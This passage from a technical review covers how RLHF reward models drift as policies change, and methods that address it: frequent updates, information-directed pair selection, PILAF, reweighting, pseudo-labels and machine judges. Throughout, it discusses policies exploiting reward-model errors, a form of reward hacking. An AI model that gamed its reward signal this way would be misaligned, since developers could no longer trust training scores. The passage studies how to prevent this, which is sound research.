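where $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's weights caused by giving this response slightly more weight in training, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those weights most increases the average score of the policy's responses. If the reward model overrates a response, accurate labels will lower its score in the next round. The second term is then negative and discourages the policy from writing it. PPO maximises only the first term, so it goes after the high score as if the reward model would never change.

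The researchers add an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. They report that this prevented collapse in simulations and gave better responses than standard iterated RLHF with Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Their proofs assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that only one setting of the weights is best. Large neural networks don't meet this assumption. The correction also relies on accurate labels. If labelers overrate the same response as the reward model, their comparisons will support its high score, and the correction won't discourage the policy from giving it.

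## How often should the reward model be updated, and which pairs should people compare?

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the policy trained for thousands of steps between batches of comparisons, and each comparison used two ordinary samples from it. Developers can instead update the reward model after every few dozen comparisons, so that the policy never moves far between corrections, and choose pairs that are likely to be more informative. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested both changes at Google DeepMind.

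### Four procedures

The policy was a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, starting from a supervised version. The team had 200,000 training prompts and went through them in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. It ran four procedures:

| Procedure | Policy that writes the compared responses | Updates to the reward model and policy | Pair that the judge compares |
|---|---|---|---|
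| Offline | Supervised policy | Once, after all the comparisons | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Every 400 batches, restarting both and using all comparisons so far | Two random samples |
| Online | Latest policy, replaced after every batch | After every batch, continuing from the current weights | Two of 16 samples, picked at random |
| Information-directed exploration | Latest policy, replaced after every batch | After every batch, continuing from the current weights | The two of 16 samples with the most uncertain outcome |

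The periodic version pools comparisons and restarts the policy, the combination that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Asghari and colleagues say shorter periods help more, but each period requires training both networks again. The online version avoids this by continuing from the current weights.

Frequent updates can correct an error while it is still small. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response, and training has raised that kind to 2% of the policy's output. If pairs are chosen at random, two or three in each batch of 64 will contain exactly one such response. The judge's verdicts on those pairs then start to lower its score before such responses dominate the policy's output. If 400 batches pass between updates, the policy trains to the end against the faulty score.

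### Finding the pair that the heads disagree about

For information-directed exploration, the team added 100 reward heads to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each head sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the comparisons. Where the comparisons determine a score, the trained networks can compensate for the random ones, and the heads come to agree. On unfamiliar responses, the random networks keep the heads' scores different. A separate head, without a random network, supplies the scores that train the policy.

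The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Each head $z$ predicts the probability $p_z$ that the judge will prefer one response to the other, and the judge receives the pair with the largest variance across heads:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

The variance is zero when all the heads make the same prediction, whether that is 50%, meaning the responses are equally good, or 95%. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the verdict will show which half was wrong. The average prediction is 50% both for this pair and for a pair that all the heads put at 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

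One prompt asked whether the sentiment of a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." On a reading-comprehension prompt, the two responses in the most informative pair reached the same conclusion but supported it differently, so the method doesn't select only pairs that disagree about the answer.

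### What the win rates show

Asghari and colleagues measured how often each policy's responses beat the supervised policy's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Information-directed exploration did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Earlier work on active exploration had reported two- to fivefold reductions in the number of choices needed.

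How much of the saving comes from each change is harder to tell:

- **Fresh responses.** The periodic procedure differs from the offline one mainly in who writes the compared responses, and it had the higher win rate. However, 400 batches contain 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 the periodic procedure was still collecting responses from the supervised policy. It can't show how much fresh responses contributed to the headline result.
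- **Frequent updates.** The online procedure changes more than the schedule. Its policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, including responses to extra prompts without labels. It also has a correction against collapse that the offline and periodic procedures lack.
- **Choice of pair.** This is the cleanest comparison, because the online and information-directed procedures train in much the same way. The second replaces the linear reward head with a small multilayer network, but the team found that this change didn't help the other procedures. Choosing pairs therefore seems to account for most of the difference between the two.

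Overtraining is unlikely to explain why the offline policy did worse. The team saved checkpoints during training and used the one with the best win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

The team also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. The team's best result with this method was somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than online training with a reward model. This fits the earlier evidence that separate reward models generalise better to new responses than a policy's implicit reward does. However, this is only one team's best result, and methods without a reward model may have room to improve.

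### The collapse in earlier online runs

Earlier online methods improved at first and then deteriorated sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both gave worse policies in their tests. They instead added a small positive constant $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update is

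$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own past weights.

Each pair enters training in both orders. Without the nudge $\epsilon$, a predicted preference of 80% gives the better response a signal of +0.30 and the worse one −0.30. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the signals are +0.35 and −0.25. With the same $\epsilon$, a near tie at 52% gives signals of +0.07 and +0.03, so training makes both responses more probable.

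The nudge may work because the policy samples each token of a candidate response from only the five most probable tokens. Lowering the probability of a sampled token can move probability to tokens outside those five, which the policy has not sampled. If $S$ is the total probability of the five tokens, the average effect of the nudge at that step is $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log S$, which pushes probability back towards them. If the policy sampled from the full distribution, the nudge would have zero average effect.

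### A simulated judge and a projected thousandfold gain

This experiment replaced human comparisons with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scored both responses, and the preferred one was sampled using the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for those scores. The model's preferences are probably more complex than a 9-billion-parameter model can represent, which makes the test more demanding. But they are never circular, they don't change over time, and each choice is available immediately. The same model also determined the final win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns to produce responses that this particular reward model prefers.

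Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with 1 million choices would match offline training with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The projection comes from fitting the following curve to the win rates of each method after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the study, so small errors in $b$ matter a lot. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 2.0, the gain at a million would be 500, and at 1.8 it would be about 230. The curve also assumes that every method's win rate eventually approaches 100%.

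*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, describes the tenfold saving as solid within this simulator but expresses less confidence that the trend would hold with human labelers, other prompts or stronger starting models.

### When two samples make a poor pair

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive how much a comparison can teach a reward model. If the true rewards of the two responses differ by $u^*$, the information is proportional to

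$$\sigma(u^*)\,\sigma(-u^*)\;g\,g^{\top}$$

where $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards with respect to the model's weights. The first part is largest, at 0.25, when people are evenly split, because then the outcome is hardest to predict. The second part is large when the responses differ in ways that depend on different weights. A good pair is therefore close in quality but different in content.

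Two samples from the current policy often meet only the first condition. "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are equally good and $g$ is almost zero, so the label is nearly random and provides almost no information. Training makes this worse because the policy's output becomes less varied as it is optimised.

Pairs from one policy can also leave some kinds of difference untested. Suppose the tiny reward model that scored summaries by detail and brevity is trained on pairs from a policy whose summaries lose a point of brevity for every point of detail they gain. Every pair then trades one for the other, so the labels can show how much more detail counts than brevity, but not whether either is good. The reward model has no basis for scoring a later summary that gains on both.

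### PILAF's sampling rule

Feng and colleagues have another objection to drawing both responses from the current policy. They work with DPO, where the policy supplies its own implicit reward $r_\theta$. Suppose that it predicts a gap of $u$ between two responses and the true gap is $u^*$. The loss corrects the policy in proportion to the error in the predicted probability, $\sigma(u^*)-\sigma(u)$. To increase the true objective as fast as possible, the correction should be proportional to $u^*-u$. For small errors,

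$$\sigma(u^*)-\sigma(u)\approx\sigma'(u)\,(u^*-u)$$

The slope $\sigma'(u)$ is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and only 0.045 at a gap of 3, so ordinary training gives too little weight to errors on pairs that the policy considers one-sided. Sampling those pairs more often compensates for this. The frequency has to rise by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)} = 2+e^{u}+e^{-u}$$

This sum gives a sampling rule. The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from $\pi_\theta$ as usual. The other two terms correspond to drawing one response from an "optimistic" policy, proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{r_\theta}$, and the other from a "pessimistic" policy, proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{-r_\theta}$.

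In PILAF's simplified version, a coin flip decides whether both responses come from the current policy or one comes from each of the tilted policies. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the current and reference policies' scores for each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities, the optimistic policy uses $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the pessimistic one uses $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The optimistic policy slightly extends the change that training has made to the reference policy, and the pessimistic one slightly reverses it, so the labeler's choice between their responses shows whether that change was an improvement. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, but each pair still needs only one human comparison.

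The team tested the rule with Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward, replaced the labelers and scored the final policies. In the iterative setting, the team collected labels for all the prompts and then trained the policy on them. In the online setting, they collected new labels at every step.

| How the pair was chosen | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative (nats) | Reward, online | KL, online (nats) |
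|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF got the highest reward in both settings. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. In the online setting, its reward was barely higher than with ordinary sampling, but the policy moved much less from the reference. PILAF also recovered better when training started from a policy that had overfitted to old comparisons. With ordinary sampling, that policy kept moving away from the reference with little gain in reward.

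Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the policy's shortfall from the best possible objective is at most proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of trainable weights and $n$ the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires a policy that can represent the true reward. It is also of little use when fine-tuning 8 billion weights, since $n$ will never come close to $d$. The experiments are better evidence for the method, though they use implicit rewards and a simulated judge. The paper extends the theory to PPO but doesn't test it with a separate reward model.

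### Two methods from 2026

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods spend labels on the wrong kind of uncertainty. A reward model may be very unsure how large a gap is and still be sure which response is better. They give each pair a confidence interval around its predicted gap $\hat u$, with half-width $D$, and ask people about the pair with the largest

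$$D-|\hat u|$$

This value is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning either response could still be better. If a predicted gap of 2 could be off by 1.5, the value is −0.5, and the pair needs no more labels. If a predicted gap of 0.1 could be off by 0.5, the value is 0.4, even though the uncertainty is much smaller.

In one constructed case, $d$ pairs have independent rewards, and the true reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is $\varepsilon$. A method that reduces every uncertainty equally needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while this rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first needs about 10,000 labels and the second about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

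Zhao and Jun prove that a more elaborate algorithm based on the same idea ranks every pair in a fixed pool correctly with high probability. If no true gap exceeds 3, the leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a factor of about 2.8 of the minimum for any method, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory assumes fixed features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. In tests with a frozen Gemma 2 model and existing human labels from Anthropic's dataset, the simple rule consistently gave more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods.

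However, the pool of pairs never changed, and RLHF does not need every pair to be ranked correctly. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01, choosing the worse one barely lowers the policy's reward, but this rule may use many labels to determine which is worse. Zhao and Jun do not establish how their gains in accuracy would affect the trained policy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the policy's objective instead of filtering its responses. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs unlike those that labelers have already compared:

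$$b(x,y,y')=c\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}\,,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

Here $\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the sum runs over past comparisons $s$, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The bonus for a direction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons that tested it.

The guarantee limits how much less often the policy's responses win than an optimal policy's would. Summed over $T$ comparisons, this shortfall grows no faster than about $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $d/\sqrt T$. With the 512 features used in the experiments and all constants set to 1, the bound on the average falls below 1 only after about 262,000 comparisons. Until then it adds no information, because a difference between two win rates can't exceed 1.

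Zhang and colleagues also give a bound of about $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ for tasks with diverse features, where $\gamma$ measures the diversity. But they assume that every $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$. The bound is then at least $d\sqrt T$, so diversity doesn't improve the rate.

In experiments with Llama 3 8B and a simulated judge, DEPO covered more directions than ordinary iterative DPO. After three rounds, it scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for iterative DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier exploration method.

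One of their tests supports the usual practice of comparing two responses from the current policy. The final win rate was 92.5% with these pairs. When one response came from the previous policy and the other from the reference, the win rate was 91.7%, and the average reward was also lower. Comparing a new policy with an old one produces more varied pairs, but they can be too easy.

### When random pairs do as well

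*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found that choosing pairs had little or no benefit over random selection in online DPO. It suggests that the policy's samples are already varied enough, and that pretraining gives models enough knowledge to learn from almost any of them. It tested only one selection method, on two datasets and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. That method chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by reward gap. A method that measures disagreement among reward heads could do better.

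*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several methods for selecting pairs, including some designed for "dueling bandits", a problem where a learner tries to find the best option by comparing two at a time. The dueling-bandit methods found good responses but produced worse training data than random selection, because they often paired two strong responses. Pairing a strong response with a much weaker one worked better.

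This is compatible with the advice to compare responses of similar quality. Under the formula for the information in a pair, close pairs are more informative only if their features differ enough. Suppose two strong answers have equal rewards and their features differ by 0.5. The information is $0.25\times0.5^2=0.06$. If a strong and a weak answer have a reward gap of 2 and their features differ by 2, it is $0.105\times2^2=0.42$, nearly seven times as much.

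### What human labeling allows

Human labelers can't easily keep up with a schedule that updates the reward model after every 64 comparisons. Collecting 20,000 comparisons this way takes 313 batches. If each batch took an hour, labeling would run around the clock for 13 days. With the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes as typical, it would take six years. Meta's average weekly batch for Llama 2 was larger than even the 25,600 comparisons that DeepMind's periodic version collects between updates.

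Developers often can't choose when to collect comparisons either. Lambert says that labeling vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and that buyers have to reserve specialists in mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A team may be unable to postpone the work even if it realises that its next policy would produce more useful comparisons. Inexperienced teams sometimes reach the end of a contract still collecting comparisons from models they have little confidence in. Data that don't fit easily into the training pipeline can go stale, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth probably never contribute to a final model.

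Choosing which pairs people compare still helps with large batches, but less. The 100 reward heads can't be updated until the labels arrive, so using them to choose a batch may produce thousands of comparisons that all provide the same information. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 because waiting for each label would be impractical. The coverage matrix $V$ in DEPO depends on which responses people compare, not on which they prefer, so a developer could update it while selecting a batch and avoid choosing the same kind of pair repeatedly.

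Users of a deployed model can supply comparisons faster than a vendor. ChatGPT and other applications sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better, though Lambert notes that developers may use the users' choices only for evaluation. He reproduces two nearly identical responses that ChatGPT once showed him, each from a different test model.

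## Can the reward model be kept accurate without new human comparisons?

A policy can generate as many new responses as a developer wants, but the responses don't show which of them people would prefer. Methods that avoid new human comparisons must get that information from another source, such as the old comparisons, the policy itself or a machine judge. Several of these methods have produced better policies in experiments, but it is less clear that they did so by making the reward model more accurate on the new responses.

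### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the comparisons of the supervised policy's responses but give more weight to comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's. A reward model that is too simple to be accurate on all responses should then make its errors on those the policy no longer produces.

Ideally, training would minimise the average loss on comparisons of the current policy $\pi^i$. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability of getting a particular comparison (a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one) when policy $\pi$ writes the responses, and let $\ell_\theta$ be the reward model's loss on it. Multiplying and dividing by the supervised policy's probability gives

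$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\pi^i}}\big[\ell_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}}}\left[\frac{P_{\pi^i}(x,y_c,y_r)}{P_{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}}(x,y_c,y_r)}\;\ell_\theta(x,y_c,y_r)\right]$$

so an average over old comparisons can stand in for an average over new ones, if each old comparison gets the fraction as its weight. The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ are the same for both policies, so they cancel. This leaves the importance weight

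$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

which a developer can compute from the two policies without asking anyone for a label.

Reweighting old comparisons changes where a simple reward model makes its errors, but it can't replace missing comparisons. In the example with three kinds of response, about 2 in 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy contain exactly one overrated response. After the policy trains at $\beta=0.5$, such a comparison gets a weight of 97 if the other response is ordinary and 720 if it is good. The total weight of these two or so comparisons is then 318 on average, which matches the number of such comparisons in 1,000 fresh ones. But they still represent only about two human judgements, so the score of overrated responses remains as uncertain as before.

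Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, weighted training reaches the lowest possible loss on the new policy's pairs. For $N$ comparisons, their bound on the excess loss includes the term

$$W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest loss on any pair, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The team had 278,496 comparisons. With $\delta=5\%$, this term is smaller than $C$ only if $W$ is below about 194. If a policy has moved 19 nats, a typical pair of its own responses has a weight of $e^{38}$, or about $3\times10^{16}$.

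The team therefore flattened the weights in its language-model experiments, replacing $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001$$

### What the reweighted reward models achieved

As in the tests of PILAF, Skywork-Reward replaced the labelers and judged the results. After every 100,000 training samples, the team retrained the proxy reward model with new weights, reset part of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the supervised one. The table gives the share of prompts on which each policy beat a reference response:

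| Task and policy | Supervised | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | Two reward models in turn | Three reward models in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
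| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward models added about 19% to the training time.

The whole procedure clearly works better than ordinary RLHF in these tests, but it changes several things at once. The team separated some of them in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

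| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved to a recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 1.1 to 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from chance, because PPO's win rate with this model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three runs.

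The flattened weights also make reweighting an unlikely source of the rest. For old comparisons whose responses have become more or less probable under the new policy, they come to:

| Change in the pair's probability | Full weight | Flattened weight |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{38}$ times as probable | $3\times10^{16}$ | 1.002 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| $e^{38}$ times less probable | $3\times10^{-17}$ | 0.96 |
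| $e^{100}$ times less probable | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 0.90 |

No weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023, and a pair that the new policy would almost never generate keeps 90% of its influence. The retrained reward model therefore minimises almost the same loss as the original. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent of 0.001 as roughly averaging over tokens, but averaging over two responses of 106 tokens each would require an exponent of about 0.005.

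If reweighting produced the gain, stronger weights should change it. With $\alpha=1$ and exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rates show no trend as the exponent increases, even though an exponent of 0.03 would make the weights in the second and fourth rows of a similar calculation differ severalfold.

Retraining may help simply because a new reward model fitted to the same comparisons can make different mistakes, in which case the policy stops gaining from some of the errors it had learned to exploit. The team could have tested this by retraining the reward model with equal weights, but it reports no such run. The best evidence for reweighting itself is the demonstration with a four-unit reward model described earlier. That experiment used the full weights, and the policy got close to the best possible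 reward in three rounds.

### When a reward model labels its own data

A developer can also have the reward model label pairs of new responses and then train it on those labels. Researchers call them pseudo-labels. The gradient derived earlier shows why this can preserve the reward model's errors. If a share $q$ of the labels favours the first response in a pair, the average training step changes the score gap in proportion to

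$$q-\sigma(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the current gap. In the example with three kinds of response, the reward model scores an overrated response 3 points above an ordinary one, when it should be 1 point below:

| Source of the labels | Labels favouring the overrated response | $q-\sigma(3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | −0.68 |
| Reward model, drawing labels from its own probabilities | 95% | 0 |
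| Reward model, always choosing the higher score | 100% | +0.05 |

When a reward model overrates a response, human labels would quickly reduce that response's score. Labels drawn from the model's own probabilities leave the score unchanged on average, and always labeling the higher-scoring response as preferred makes the error slightly worse. Pseudo-labels, which a model generates in place of human labels, can improve a reward model only if they include some information that its scores lack.

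Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use agreement among the policy's responses to create new preference pairs. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of them, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. The researchers add these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward model, and then train a new policy starting from the supervised one.

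On 805 instructions, human judges preferred the resulting policy to an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With simulated judges, the figures were 50.2% and 46.8%. The standard error of each difference is up to about 2.5 points, so neither gain is conclusive, though the method also came out ahead in two smaller tests. In Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings.

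The synthetic labels were also inaccurate. They agreed with the simulated judge on 59% of pairs, compared with 56% for picking whichever response the original reward model scored higher. If their errors were random, about eight such labels would contain as much information as one that is right 75% of the time. But some of the errors are probably systematic. Preferred responses averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449, so the labels could teach the reward model to favour longer responses.

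Agreement is most informative when a question has one correct answer. The filter mostly rejected open-ended prompts, such as a request for a five-word sentence about someone's day, but developers need human preferences most for these prompts. The method can also fail after overoptimisation. At $\beta=0.25$ in the three-kinds example, 96% of responses are overrated. If they share a meaning, they will form the largest group, and the new labels will favour them.

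### Letting the reward model see the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model the policy's last hidden states for a response along with the text. An attention layer extracts useful information from these states, and training gradually increases their influence on the score. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this layer and the scoring head, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The loss combines the Bradley–Terry term with a term that spreads the scores further apart.

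These results are for RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Chat win rate, Llama 3 8B | Summary win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring head retrained on pseudo-labels | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, without retraining | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

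Pseudo-labels without the hidden states helped slightly on chat but made summaries worse. Huang and colleagues say the benefit was limited because the pseudo-labels come from the original reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise in R2M lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information.

However, they don't contain human judgements of the new responses, and greater accuracy may not be the only reason for the gain. When the team removed the Bradley–Terry term and kept only the term that spreads scores apart, the chat win rate was still 35.7%. With RLOO, stretching all the scores has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and the R2M policies did move further from their starting point. But this can't be the whole explanation, because R2M also helped with GRPO, which normally rescales the scores for each prompt to a standard spread.

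R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard preference dataset, UltraFeedback, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The test pairs weren't drawn from the optimised policy, so this gain doesn't show that R2M counteracts distribution shift. Showing that would require independent judgements of pairs from successive versions of the policy.

### Adapting without any new labels

Lang and colleagues also tried a version without synthetic labels. It treats two of the policy's responses to a prompt as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share and discard the rest. Its human win rate was 56.5%, which falls between the rates for PPO and the version with labels. But two responses to the same prompt can differ in quality, and a reward model has to detect that difference. Only the old human comparisons, which remain in the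 training loss, discourage the model from discarding it.

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaRM, which alternates between preserving the preferences in the original comparisons and making the reward model distinguish more sharply between new responses. Dou and colleagues report that this improves the policy over repeated rounds. The earlier work on reward models as teachers showed that wider gaps between scores can speed up reinforcement learning. But the new responses have no labels, so the reward model can rank them only by what it learned from the old comparisons.

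Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to carry preferences over from labelled "source" data to unlabelled "target" data. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to tell source and target responses apart. The rest of the network trains to make this impossible while still predicting the human preferences in the source data. The reward model should then rely on features that mean the same in both. If the reward can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between responses, Wu and Choudhury give the bound

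$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the source responses to turn them into the target ones.

They tested four kinds of transfer:

| From labelled data | To unlabelled data | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% |
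| Clean text | Noisy text | Accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten safety examples | Full safety dataset | Accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Short arguments | Long student essays | Correlation with ratings | 0.508 | 0.556 |

On the essays, training on labelled target data gave a correlation of 0.855, so DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap. DIAL did best when the responses differed mainly in language or style, or came from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

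The change from a supervised policy to an optimised one may be harder to handle, because the relationship between a feature and quality can change. In the earlier example, people preferred the longer of two short summaries but the shorter of two long ones. If DIAL makes the reward model treat long pairs like short ones, the model may wrongly score the longer summary higher in the long pairs too. None of the four tests involves a policy that changes in response to the reward model's scores.

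### Machine judges and stored answers

A machine judge can label the policy's new responses at every step. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used programs as judges on several simple tasks, such as writing 50 words with as many different nouns as possible. The programs labelled a few thousand pairs during training. The reward model learned from these and then labelled many more to train the policy. In the noun task, the program supplied 1,000 new labels and the reward model supplied 16,000.

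With the same number of labels from the program, this raised the true reward faster than training the policy on those labels alone, and it reached a higher reward on two tasks. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model needed the new labels to judge new responses accurately. They used the reward model's own labels to make better use of the program's labels, and never to retrain the reward model.

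For tasks without a program to check the answer, a stronger language model or a larger reward model can supply the labels, as in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues. New labels improved the policies in those simulations, but the model that supplied the labels also evaluated the results.

The judge must also have information that the reward model lacks. When Lang and colleagues had the policy compare its own responses, its labels matched the simulated judge's only 52% of the time.

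In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by storing human judgements in a form that remains useful as the policy changes. The policy they train is a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. It can pick the right response for bad reasons, so they also reward it for a sound critique. A second network learns to score the critiques. It is also called a MetaRM, but is unrelated to the method by Dou and colleagues.

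Before training, people write critiques of some of the pairs. At every training step, GPT-5 mini checks whether the policy's latest critiques of those pairs make the same main points as the human ones. The results update the MetaRM, which then scores the policy's critiques of pairs that have no human critique. The human critiques can still serve as a standard as the policy changes because the pairs stay the same.

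The team checked 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini judged 86% of them correctly when it compared them with human critiques in this way, and only 49% without the human critiques. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that much of the useful information came from people rather than from GPT-5 mini.

A MetaRM trained only at the start became less accurate during reinforcement learning, while one updated throughout stayed accurate. This is direct evidence that updating a scorer during training can preserve its accuracy. Rewarding sound critiques raised the trained judge's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%, based on the individual scores, though the paper gives the latter average as 64.8%. Updating the MetaRM and checking the critiques made each training step about 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

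The method doesn't transfer easily to a policy that writes stories or advice, because a human critique of two old stories isn't enough to judge a new one. New responses can be checked against a stored answer when the question is fixed, as in mathematics or in judging a fixed pair.

### Leaving the reward model fixed and limiting the damage

An alternative that takes less work is to accept that a reward model will be wrong about some responses and limit how much the policy exploits those errors, usually by tuning the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient for ordinary PPO and found that 0.03 gave a higher gold score than the default of 0.05, although no setting matched their full method. They kept 0.05 for PPO in their main results, so their method's advantage over well-tuned PPO is probably smaller than the table of win rates suggests.

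Moving the KL reference also lets the policy go further from the supervised policy, and this helped even though the reward model stayed the same. In that experiment, the original reward model was still useful at distances that the standard penalty discouraged. If PPO stops improving, a developer should therefore check whether the penalty is too strong before concluding that the reward model needs new data.

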